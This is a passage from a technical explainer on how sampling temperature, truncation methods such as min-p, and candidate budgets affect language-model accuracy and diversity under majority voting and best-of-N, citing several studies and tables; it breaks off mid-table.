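A trial on a few dozen questions can show whether a budget produces real alternatives. The user draws the planned number of candidates at the planned temperature and counts the distinct final answers and reasoning paths for each question. Equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 count as one. To compare reasoning paths, the user can ignore the wording and look only at the calculations or main steps.

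The eight made-up candidates for the bike-trip question contain four distinct answers (40, 25, 35 and 45). They contain five distinct calculations if the order of subtraction matters and four if it doesn't, because two candidates reach 25 by subtracting the same distances in a different order. Either convention works if it stays the same across temperatures.

Counting distinct texts would exaggerate the variety among candidates. One candidate might write "60 − 20 = 40" and another "taking the first 20 miles off the 60 leaves 40". They share almost no wording but make the same mistake, so the second adds nothing to coverage. On "ruin names", GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 95% of questions, but it didn't produce the same text in all ten runs on any question.

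Matching answers don't prove that candidates are duplicates either, because different calculations can lead to the same result. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) measures agreement as the share of candidates that give the majority answer. Agreement is three-eighths for the bike-trip candidates. For exact greedy copies it is always 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong, so high agreement at a very low temperature is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

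The check is most informative on questions the model gets wrong, since an easy question may produce only one answer at any sensible temperature. If the wrong candidates all follow the same path, the user can repeat the trial at a higher temperature to see whether new paths appear. If the texts are still identical word for word at T = 1, the cause may be a software error, such as using the same random seed for every request. If the paths vary but nearly all lead to the same wrong answer, a majority vote will still return that answer.

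## Why high temperatures lower accuracy

Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to pick tokens to which it assigns low probability. One such token often does no harm, but a solution contains hundreds of tokens, and a poor choice makes further poor choices more likely. Past a certain temperature, most candidates turn into nonsense before they reach an answer.

### The long tail of unlikely tokens

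A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and usually only a few make sense at a given point. Each of the others is very unlikely, but when a high temperature flattens the distribution, together they can take a large share of the probability.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The probability that the next token is "light" falls from 98.3% at T = 1 to 34.4% at T = 3. The six tokens that the paper lists, including "sunlight" and "water", together hold about 99.9% of the probability at T = 1 and 54% at T = 3. The other 46% goes to tokens that together held about 0.1% at T = 1.

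### How small risks add up

Suppose every token has the same small chance q of derailing the solution, and a derailed solution never recovers. Then the share of solutions still intact after n tokens is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of derailing per token | Intact after 200 tokens | Intact after 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 13% |
| 1% | 13% | 2% |

Doubling the length of solutions squares the share that stay intact, so long solutions should fail at lower temperatures than short ones. La Rosa tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B at temperatures up to 2.0. All three models fell below half their T = 0.7 accuracy at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where their answers were about half as long.

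The formula leaves out two opposing effects. A model can recover from an odd token, but each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so one mistake can lead to another. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) presents a search method designed partly around this problem. At each step of a solution, the method randomly chooses which partial solutions to keep, favouring those with better scores. A separate temperature controls how random that choice is, and the method can lower it step by step to limit the build-up of errors.

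### The jump in entropy

Du and colleagues measured this feedback using entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when one token is certain and 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely.

The researchers sampled text at a range of temperatures and averaged the entropy over its tokens. As temperature increased, the average rose slowly and then jumped. A higher temperature raises entropy by itself because it flattens the token distribution, so they also measured entropy at the same temperatures while forcing the model to follow text it had written with greedy decoding. On that fixed text, entropy stayed low even at temperatures where it had jumped for sampled text.

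Since the temperature was the same in both measurements, the gap between them must come from the text. The model's predictions probably become less certain as the text gets worse because garbled text has no obvious continuation. Detecting the jump doesn't require knowing any correct answers, and Du and colleagues use it in TURN, their method for choosing the temperature.

### A model of error and recovery

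Du and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of the process. It has 10 proper tokens, with scores that vary around 0, and 30,000 improper tokens, each with a score of −10. The error rate x is the chance that the next token is improper. It starts at x₀, the value that the softmax gives at the chosen temperature, and changes after every token:

- After an improper token, x rises to 1 − (1 − x)^α.
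- After a proper token, x falls to x^α, or to x₀ if that is higher.

The constant α is greater than 1 and sets how strongly each token affects the next. If α = 2 and the error rate is 10%, an improper token raises the error rate to 19%, while a proper one lowers it to 1% or x₀. The table below uses α = 2 and, for simplicity, gives all ten proper tokens a score of 0.

| Temperature | Starting error rate | Error rate after five improper tokens in a row | Chance that the next five tokens are all improper |
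|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.19% | 6% | About 1 in 40 billion |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 30% | About 1 in 7 million |
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 75% | About 1 in 12,000 |
| 1.0 | 12% | 98% | About 1 in 170 |

Raising T from 0.8 to 1.0 multiplies the starting error rate by 11 and the chance of five improper tokens in a row by about 40,000. With the simplified scores, a text of 512 tokens, the length Du and colleagues simulated, would usually contain such a run at T = 1.0 and almost never at T = 0.8. Recovery is unlikely once the error rate has reached 98%.

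In the full simulation, entropy rose slowly and then sharply, as it does in real language models, and the share of improper tokens climbed quickly after the turning point. Varying α from 1.5 to 3 hardly moved the turning point but changed how fast errors increased beyond it.

The simulation shows that feedback between errors is enough to produce a sudden collapse, but not that real models follow the same rules. It labels each token proper or improper regardless of context, and it leaves out plausible mistakes, such as the 3 in "1 + 1 = 3", which a model can make at any temperature.

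La Rosa's results suggest that runaway errors cause most of the loss. In the six models that lost at least 17 points on MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that were wrong because they hit the length limit or were unreadable rose by 26 to 78 points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, while the share of completed wrong answers did not rise. La Rosa also had Claude Fable 5.1 label a sample of answers without telling it the temperature. Of the sampled Llama 3.1 answers that hit the limit, Claude labeled all those at T = 1.3 degenerate and all those at T = 0.7 coherent.

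Sampling at T = 1.3 kept three of the six models from finishing many of their attempts, but the answers they did finish were about as accurate as greedy answers to the same questions. The other three models also became less accurate on the answers they finished.

Training affects how much accuracy a model loses at high temperatures. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38.

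### High temperatures under three selection rules

Drawing more candidates recovers only part of the accuracy lost at high temperatures. In *CarBoN*, Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500 at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1, with budgets from 1 to 64 candidates. They compared majority vote, best-of-N and weighted best-of-N.

Lower temperatures generally gave higher accuracy under all three rules, and accuracy dropped sharply at the highest temperatures, such as T = 1.6. At very low temperatures, extra candidates added little, especially under majority vote and weighted best-of-N. The main experiments used T = 0.8 because it gave the best results overall. The researchers cite an earlier finding that sampling at T = 1.0 sometimes made a model switch to Chinese characters in the middle of a solution.

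The compounding calculation helps explain why a larger budget doesn't fully solve the problem. With a budget of 64, about eight candidates are usable on average if 13% are intact, but only about one if 2% are. The model still has to generate all 64, and the broken candidates can skew a vote because any with a readable answer still count.

### When more variety stops being useful

Raising the temperature makes candidates more varied, but much of the added variety can be mistakes. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with many good solutions, drawing 16 candidates per problem at three temperatures from Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B.

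In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and the researchers measured the share of known solution types it found. In Forward Synthesis, a chemistry task, they counted how many of the proposed molecules were clearly different from one another. In TestCaseGen, the model writes tests for a program, and they measured the share of the program's lines that the correct tests ran.

| Task and model | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | Change in quality from T = 1.0 to T = 1.5 |
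|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, Qwen3-8B | 60.8% | 61.8% | 62.5% | −3% |
| Game of 24, GPT-OSS-120B | 60.5% | 62.1% | 67.0% | −3% |
| TestCaseGen, GPT-OSS-120B | 79.7% | 81.5% | 82.8% | −6% |
| TestCaseGen, Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 70.6% | 68.6% | −17% |
| Forward Synthesis, GPT-OSS-120B | 3.19 | 3.26 | 2.42 | −44% |
| Forward Synthesis, Qwen3-8B | 7.28 | 7.63 | 7.13 | −46% |

The last column gives the relative change in accuracy, or in the researchers' product-quality score for Forward Synthesis. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased useful variety in all six cases. Raising it again to 1.5 increased useful variety only in the three cases where quality fell by 6% or less. In the other three, the model lost more good solutions than the extra randomness added. On Forward Synthesis, both models found fewer distinct molecules at T = 1.5 than at T = 0.5.

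### Removing the tail

Truncation reduces the loss of accuracy by removing unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-p and min-p do this differently at T = 3, as the rainbow example shows.

| Setting | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| T = 3, no truncation | 34.4% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 54.1% |
| T = 3, top-p | 38.2% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 49.0% |
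| T = 3, min-p | 80.9% | 19.1% | 0 | 0 |

Top-p removes a fixed share of the total probability, here about the last 10%, which is far too little when poor tokens hold around half. Min-p instead compares each token with the most likely one. If m is the minimum fraction, min-p keeps a token only when its score is within T × ln(1/m) of the top score. With m = 0.1, that distance is 2.3 at T = 1 and 6.9 at T = 3. This cut-off doesn't depend on the number of poor tokens, but it loosens as the temperature rises, so min-p can delay the decline in accuracy without preventing it.

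Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p, tested it on Mistral 7B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Temperature | GSM8K, no truncation | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, no truncation | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 27.2 | 29.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 25.2 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 26.3 |
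| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 24.6 |

At T = 1.5 on GSM8K, the model scored 18.4% with min-p and almost zero with the other two methods. Even with min-p, it scored well below the 29.6% it reached at T = 0.7 without truncation.

La Rosa found a similar pattern in more recent models. At T = 1.3, truncation improved the accuracy of all four fragile models tested with it, and the best method for each model and task restored accuracy to within six points of its T = 0.7 level. On the six models that tolerated higher temperatures, truncation had no clear benefit at T = 0.7 or T = 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, though a true gain of up to 9 points was within the statistical uncertainty.

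In La Rosa's sweep up to T = 2.0, top-p delayed the collapse in half of the model-task combinations, and min-p delayed it further. A newer method, top-nσ, prevented it over that range. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score, so it keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

Because of these differences, a temperature that works in one set-up may not work in another. For instance, Du and colleagues sampled from only the 20 most likely tokens in their MATH experiments, which may have kept their models accurate at higher temperatures than would have been possible without truncation.

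### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p outperformed other methods across benchmarks and temperatures, and ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence and rejected that conclusion.

They argued that a method can look better simply because its developers tried more settings. To test this, they ran nine models on GSM8K, in both base and instruction-trained versions, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tested plain sampling, top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), top-p and min-p, with six cut-offs for every method except plain sampling. They then compared the best score each method reached across an equal number of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods.

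The min-p researchers replied that the tests had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues reran the tests with the standard format and got nearly the same results, although min-p now scored higher for 2 of 12 models.

The two groups were partly answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared methods at the same temperature because, they argued, users often choose a temperature first. In their data, min-p has a large advantage at T = 1.5. Schaeffer and colleagues asked which method does best when the user can also change the temperature, and lowering the temperature usually works just as well. Someone who only wants the most accurate single answer therefore has little reason to combine min-p with a high temperature.

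Min-p could still be worthwhile if it made high temperatures usable for drawing many varied candidates. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this on GSM8K with a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B model, using min-p thresholds from 0 to 0.3 and temperatures from 1 to 1.6. The best threshold at T = 1 generally gave single-answer accuracy at least as high as any threshold at T = 1.6.

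They also compared coverage for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B model, using the best temperature and cut-off for each sampling method. With eight candidates, coverage was 74.4% with min-p, 73.8% with top-k, 73.7% without truncation and 69.4% with top-p. An idealized method that tried each of the model's eight most likely final answers once would have reached 87.8%. Min-p closed about a twentieth of the gap between sampling without truncation and this idealized method.

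### Chance scores and answer format

The score for nonsense output depends on the benchmark's answer format. Random guessing scores 1/k on questions with k options and almost nothing on open-ended questions. It is right about 25% of the time on GPQA, 10% on ten-option MMLU-Pro questions and 0.1% on AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers.

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right when its reasoning stays intact, but only 13% of its attempts stay intact.

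| Answer format | Accuracy if broken attempts end in a random guess | Accuracy if broken attempts give no readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended number | 8% | 8% |
| Ten options | 17% | 8% |
| Four options | 30% | 8% |

The model's reasoning has failed equally often in every row, yet it can score almost four times as high on four-option questions as on numeric ones. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore make a model look more robust to temperature than it is.

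Mistral 7B's results without truncation show both effects. At T = 1.5 it solved no GSM8K problems but scored 25.2% on GPQA, about what guessing would give. It had scored only 27.2% at T = 0.7, so its steady GPQA accuracy is weak evidence that it could still reason. At T = 2.0 its GPQA score fell to 5.8%, far below chance, most likely because many replies no longer contained a readable answer choice.

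Measured accuracy also depends on how software extracts the answers. When La Rosa's program couldn't find a properly stated answer, it took the last number in a GSM8K reply or the last letter in parentheses in an MMLU-Pro reply. Garbled text usually contains a number, so on GSM8K the program recorded a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro it usually found no such letter and recorded a failure to answer. Both count as incorrect, which is how Llama 3.2 3B could fall from 38.0% on MMLU-Pro at T = 0.7 to 5.3% at T = 1.3, about half the score expected from random guessing. At T = 1.3, 91% of its replies ran to the length limit.

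## Choosing a temperature for a given number of candidates

The best temperature for a benchmark tends to rise with the number of candidates, so the temperature that gives the most accurate single answer is often too low for sampling many candidates. A higher temperature can produce correct answers to hard questions that a model almost never solves at a low temperature, and the extra candidates make up for a lower success rate on easy questions. How much the best temperature rises depends on the model, the questions and the selection rule.

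### Why the best temperature rises with the budget

Suppose a benchmark has two questions, one easy and one hard, and a perfect checker picks out any correct candidate. At a low temperature, the model solves the easy question in 50% of attempts and the hard one in 0.1%. At a high temperature, it solves the easy question in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 3%. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

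| Budget | Low T: easy | Low T: hard | Low T: average | High T: easy | High T: hard | High T: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 30% | 3% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.4% | 47% | 76% | 11% | 44% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 50% | 94% | 22% | 58% |
| 16 | >99.9% | 1.6% | 51% | 99.7% | 39% | 69% |
| 64 | >99.9% | 6% | 53% | >99.9% | 86% | 93% |

The low temperature has the higher average with up to five candidates, and the high temperature does with six or more. But the best temperature for each question is the same in every row. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) explain that 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ rises with p for any fixed N, so the temperature that gives a question its highest p also gives it the highest coverage at every budget.

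The effect of moving to the high temperature depends on the number of candidates. With one candidate, the easy question loses 20 percentage points and the hard one gains about 3. With 64 candidates, the easy question loses less than a millionth of a point and the hard one gains about 80.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to higher temperatures increasing the variance of p, citing Jensen's inequality. But the inequality implies that variation in p between questions lowers coverage for a given average p, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ flattens as p rises. In the example, the high temperature narrows the gap between the two questions from 50 points to 27.

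Their experiment fits the two-question example. They drew 128 candidates per problem from a Mistral 7B model, using 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. A temperature of 1 worked best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest ones, higher temperatures did worse than 1 with few candidates but better with many. The useful range was narrow, because T = 1.2 did poorly in nearly all the tests. Repetition explains part of the gain from a higher temperature, since 30% to 40% of the 128 candidates repeated a solution the model had already produced.

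The best temperature rises with N only if harder questions favour higher temperatures, which isn't always true. Orly and colleagues found the best temperature for each MATH-500 question and averaged it over groups of 30 questions of similar difficulty.

| Model | Average best temperature, easy end | Average best temperature, hard end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.70 |
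| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.14 | 0.99 |

These averages leave out questions that peak at or below T = 0.1. Most of those are easy, so including them would probably make the rise steeper. On LiveCodeBench, the average rose gently as questions got harder for all four models.

### The questions that decide the result

Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

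where p is the chance of success at the question's best temperature. H is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and for small p it is close to 1/p. The two questions in the example have hardness 1.4 and 33.

At any budget, an extra candidate helps most on questions whose hardness H is close to the number of candidates N. It adds about (1/H) × exp(−N/H) to a question's coverage, which is largest when H = N. These questions are also the most sensitive to temperature, because raising a small p by 10% has nearly the same effect as drawing 10% more candidates. The table shows the effect of a 10% relative increase in p with 64 candidates.

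| Hardness | Coverage before | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | >99.9% | Less than 0.01 |
| 64 | 63% | 3.5 |
| 640 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 6,400 | 1% | 0.1 |

Temperature has little effect on the easiest questions, which the model solves at almost any sensible temperature, or on the hardest, which it rarely solves at any. Orly and colleagues calculate that the effect of temperature stays above about a third of its maximum over a roughly twentyfold range of hardness, from about 20 to 400 for a budget of 64. A larger budget shifts this range towards harder questions, and the best temperature for the benchmark shifts towards the one that works best on those questions.

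The questions used to tune the temperature therefore don't need the same mix of difficulty as the questions a user will eventually ask. To test this, the researchers randomly reweighted questions by hardness, chose temperatures on the reweighted set and measured coverage on the original one. They measured the distortion with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. When it was between 1 and 2, 99% of the chosen temperatures lost less than 10% of their performance, and about 90% still did when it was above 3. The tuning set still needs enough questions with hardness near the planned budget.

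### The best range under majority voting

Under majority voting, the best temperature for a single question can depend on the number of candidates. Suppose that at a low temperature a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. At a higher temperature, it gives the right answer only 30% of the time, but its errors are split evenly among seven wrong answers, each with a 10% chance. With one candidate, the low temperature is better. With many candidates, the higher temperature is better because the vote almost always returns the model's most common answer, which is right only at the higher temperature.

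Du and colleagues measured how temperature and the number of candidates together affect accuracy on 200 MATH problems, 40 from each difficulty level, drawing 256 candidates per problem at each temperature. Their heat map for Mistral 7B Instruct shows majority-vote accuracy for each combination. Lower temperatures tended to do better with few candidates and higher ones with many. For a given number of candidates, accuracy rose with temperature to a single peak and then declined, but it changed little near the peak.

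Because accuracy changes so little near the best temperature, the researchers report every temperature with accuracy within two percentage points of the best. This range moved only slowly as the number of candidates increased beyond 32. The table shows the range for seven of their 13 models at 128 candidates.

| Model | Training | Best range on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | General, pretrained only | 0.3–0.7 |
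| Mistral 7B Instruct | General, instruction-tuned | 0.5–0.7 |
| Mistral 7B SFT | Fine-tuned for MATH | 0.5–1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General, instruction-tuned | 0.3–0.7 |
| OpenMath2 Llama 3.1 8B | Specialised in mathematics | 0.5–1.1 |
| Llemma 7B | Mathematical base model | 0.3–0.7 |
| Llemma 7B SFT | Fine-tuned on mathematics problems | 0.7–1.5 |

Du and colleagues suggest temperatures of about 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. They also used the average entropy of a model's answers at T = 0.5 to estimate how unfamiliar the task was. The midpoint of the best temperature range tended to be lower when this entropy was higher, with a correlation of −0.90 on MATH and −0.78 on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems.

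The ranges suggest that task-tuned models can perform well at high temperatures but don't necessarily need them. A temperature of 0.7 falls within the best range for 12 of the 13 models, including all the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning raises the middle of the range largely by extending its upper end.

Some later models may need higher temperatures. The developers of Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of Qwen3-4B with further reinforcement learning, suggested T = 1.4, and Wu and colleagues used that value when they tested it. The models in the table are small and date from before long reasoning became routine, so the ranges are only a starting point for newer models.

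### TURN: choosing a temperature without correct answers

Du and colleagues designed TURN (Turning Point Temperature Selection) for users who have questions but no correct answers. It looks for the temperature just before the jump in entropy that accompanies the collapse into nonsense. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of temperatures, such as 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1.
2. Pick a question at random and generate one answer at each temperature. Repeat this many times.
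3. Calculate the average entropy of the token probabilities at each temperature. To save computation, the researchers use only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each step.
4. Take the logarithm of each average and find the first temperature where the curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards.
5. Use that temperature for majority voting, or add 0.1 for best-of-N.

The fourth step finds the point where the percentage growth in entropy stops shrinking and starts rising. The entropies below are made up for illustration.

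| Temperature | Average entropy | Growth to the next temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 114% |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | – |

Growth slows until T = 0.8 and then speeds up, so TURN would choose 0.8 for majority voting and 0.9 for best-of-N.

The extra 0.1 comes from the 13 models' results on MATH. The midpoint of the best temperature range averaged 0.78 for best-of-N and 0.68 for majority voting, a difference of 0.09, which the researchers rounded up. They reason that best-of-N can tolerate more bad candidates because it needs only one correct one. That is true when the checker is perfect, and their MBPP test of the correction used unit tests as the checker. A reward model can give a bad candidate the highest score, so the correction may be too large for ordinary best-of-N.

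TURN chose a temperature within the best range for 12 of 13 models on MATH and 11 of 13 on MBPP. On average, its accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the best temperature in the full search on MATH and 0.6 points below on MBPP. The best fixed temperatures did almost as well, losing 0.8 points on MATH (T = 0.7) and 0.9 points on MBPP (T = 0.9). TURN's half-point advantage on MATH equals one question out of 200. TURN also has the practical advantage of not needing correct answers, which the researchers needed to find the best fixed temperatures.

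The method also takes little compute. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 40 rounds kept the average loss to 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 points for ten rounds. Each round generates one answer at every temperature, so 40 rounds take 40 answers per temperature, or 640 in total on a grid of 16 temperatures. The full search used 51,200 answers per temperature.

TURN gives the same temperature regardless of the number of candidates. Du and colleagues evaluated it with 128 candidates. On their heat map, lower temperatures did better with few candidates, so TURN's choice may be too high for a small budget.

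### Temperatures fitted to each question

Tang and colleagues set a separate temperature for each question. Their method, CarBoN, draws half of its candidates at T = 0.8 and scores them with a reward model. It then fits a temperature and a correction to the token scores to make the top-scoring quarter of those candidates more probable, and draws the second half with the fitted values.

On MATH-500, the fitted temperature rose with both question difficulty and budget. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.999 between temperature and difficulty for all four models. This shows only that the averages for the five difficulty levels were in the expected order, so it is weaker evidence than the number suggests.

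Fitting the temperature alone didn't improve accuracy at the largest budget. The table shows weighted best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 with 256 candidates.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed T = 0.8 | 50.8% | 76.8% |
| Fitted temperature only | 50.6% | 76.6% |
| Fitted score correction only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Both | 51.8% | 77.8% |

A difference of 0.2 points corresponds to one question, so the first two rows are effectively equal. CarBoN fits the temperature to the text of high-scoring candidates, not to accuracy. The higher fitted temperatures on hard questions show that the high-scoring candidates were more varied, but not that sampling at a higher temperature would produce more correct answers.

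The sweep of fixed temperatures is more direct evidence. Higher temperatures gained more from extra candidates, as expected from the two-question example, but they generally still performed worse than lower temperatures at 64 candidates.

The best temperature for tree search also depends on the task. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Search for Complex Problem Solving*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a search that builds solutions step by step and explores several possible continuations. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at five temperatures from 0.25 to 1.25 and measured how much the wording varied between search paths. On both benchmarks, accuracy rose and then fell as this variation increased, and the best temperature differed between the two.

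### The dispute over mixing temperatures

Dividing the budget among several temperatures might solve more questions if different questions have different best temperatures, and Wu and colleagues argue that it does. They compared the coverage of 1,024 candidates at T = 0.6 with that of a pool containing one greedy candidate and 1,024 candidates at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. The pool's coverage was 7.3 points higher on average across four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks.

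The pool contained 12 times as many candidates, so its size could account for some or all of the gain. Guessing may also have contributed, because the largest gain, 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B, was on Hi-ToM, where each question has 15 options and a larger pool includes more lucky guesses. Guessing on Hi-ToM can't explain the whole result, since the average gain on the other four benchmarks was 6.6 points.

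To address the difference in size, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 candidates per question from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 on AIME 2025, slightly more than the mixed pool contained. After they discarded correct answers that GPT-5 judged to be guesses, this larger sample solved no more questions than 1,024 candidates had. Mixing temperatures, by contrast, raised coverage by 6.67 points.

AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so 6.67 points is two questions. The test covered one model, one exam and one temperature. It is good evidence that more sampling at T = 0.7 had stopped helping in that case, but the model might have solved one or both of the extra questions at another single temperature.

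Orly and colleagues compared mixed and single temperatures at equal budgets. They first calculated the best possible mixture. Let Pᵢⱼ be the chance of solving question i in one attempt at temperature j, and let Nⱼ be the number of candidates drawn at that temperature. The chance that every candidate for question i fails is the product of (1 − Pᵢⱼ)^Nⱼ over all temperatures. They chose the values of Nⱼ that add up to the budget and minimize the average of this chance across questions.

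Trying every combination would take too long for large budgets. But allowing fractions of a candidate makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also the global one and standard software can find it quickly. The final step is to search for a good whole-number solution close to the fractional one.

In the two-question example, sampling five candidates at either temperature alone gives an average coverage of 48.7%, while sampling two at the low temperature and three at the high one gives 50.2%. With 64 candidates, sampling all of them at the high temperature works best. Mixing helps in this example only at budgets where the two temperatures are nearly tied, and only slightly.

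Orly and colleagues found much the same with real models and budgets of up to 1,024. For each fixed temperature, there were some budgets at which the best mixture had an advantage of about 10%. The advantage was much smaller when they chose the single temperature separately for each budget. Spreading candidates evenly over the whole temperature range did only slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, because some candidates were always sampled at useful temperatures.

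### When splitting the budget pays

A simple rule explains why the gains are small. Suppose two questions have temperature profiles with the same shape but different peak temperatures. Each has a chance P_E of success at its own best temperature and almost none at the other's. At a compromise temperature between the peaks, each has a chance P_C of success.

If the user splits the budget equally between the two peaks, each question gets N/2 useful candidates and an expected N × P_E/2 correct ones. If all candidates use the compromise temperature, each question gets an expected N × P_C correct ones. When these probabilities are small, splitting is therefore better only if P_E is greater than 2P_C. With a budget of 50 and P_E = 4%, splitting gives each question a 64% chance of at least one correct candidate.

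| P_C | Coverage at the compromise temperature | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78% | Compromise |
| 2% | 64% | Nearly equal |
| 1% | 39% | Split |

Real profiles have tails, so candidates sampled at one question's best temperature still have some chance of solving the other. This makes splitting slightly more attractive. For bell-shaped profiles, Orly and colleagues put the threshold at about 1.65P_C instead of 2P_C.

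The rule leads to a way to measure how far apart questions are. A question's efficient range is the set of temperatures at which its chance of success is at least half its peak. When the ranges of two questions overlap, a single temperature in the overlap usually serves both at least as well as splitting the candidates between two temperatures.

The efficient ranges narrow slowly as questions get harder. On MATH-500, a single temperature fell within the efficient range of every question in the easiest group. In the group with the least overlap, always one of the two hardest, the best single temperature covered only a third to two-thirds of the questions, depending on the model. Mixing temperatures can therefore help most on very hard questions. At any given budget, however, most of the other questions are too easy or too hard for temperature to matter, and those where it does matter are similar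 in difficulty and often share a good temperature.

The two groups' results are compatible. Wu and colleagues compared a mixture of temperatures with a default temperature they hadn't tuned for large budgets, while Orly and colleagues compared it with a temperature they had tuned for them. The second group also left out questions with less than a 0.1% chance of success at their best temperature, some of which could become solvable with more than 12,000 candidates. For coverage with budgets of up to about 1,000 candidates, the evidence favours tuning one temperature. With much larger budgets, or no means of tuning, spreading candidates evenly across temperatures is a reasonable precaution.

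An even spread can use less than the full budget on some questions. Wu and colleagues skip the temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3 and draw one candidate at each of the others in every round. They stop sampling a question when at least 80% of the candidates at every temperature agree and the majority answer is the same at all of them. This cut computation by 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model, and lowered average coverage by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

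### Choosing a temperature in practice

**With labelled questions.** The user can measure the best temperature directly:

1. Collect questions similar to the real ones, including plenty that the model solves about once in N attempts.
2. Draw more than N candidates per question at each of several temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. If the best result is at either end, extend the grid.
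3. Calculate accuracy at the planned budget with the planned selection rule. The unbiased pass@k formula gives coverage. For a vote or a reward model, the user can repeatedly pick N of the stored candidates at random and apply the rule to them.
4. Choose a temperature near the middle of the range that comes within about two points of the best, and check it on questions that played no part in the choice.

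For 200 questions, five temperatures and 256 candidates, this takes 256,000 answers. A smaller trial can first rule out temperatures that are clearly too high or too low. The user can also find the best temperature for any smaller budget from the stored candidates, and needs new samples only if the budget grows well beyond the original plan.

Someone with reliable unit tests doesn't need labels, because the tests already show which candidates are correct.

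A user without labeled data can start with the developer's recommended temperature. If the software reports enough token probabilities to estimate entropy, TURN can provide a second estimate from a few hundred answers. If it doesn't, about 0.7 is a reasonable first choice for majority voting with an older general-purpose model, and somewhat less if the budget is only a few candidates. Before generating the full set of candidates, the user should check a sample of answers for incoherence and count the duplicates.

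**When the provider fixes the temperature.** Some commercial models, such as OpenAI's o1, don't let users choose a temperature. Limits can differ between versions and modes, so users need to check the current documentation for the exact model. If 20 replies to the same prompt at the lowest permitted temperature vary as much as 20 at the highest, the setting may have no effect.

With the temperature fixed, the user can still change the budget, the prompt and the model. On MATH-500, Yang and colleagues compared majority votes over candidates from four models with votes over the same number of candidates from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct alone.

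| Budget | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only | Four models |
|---|---|---|
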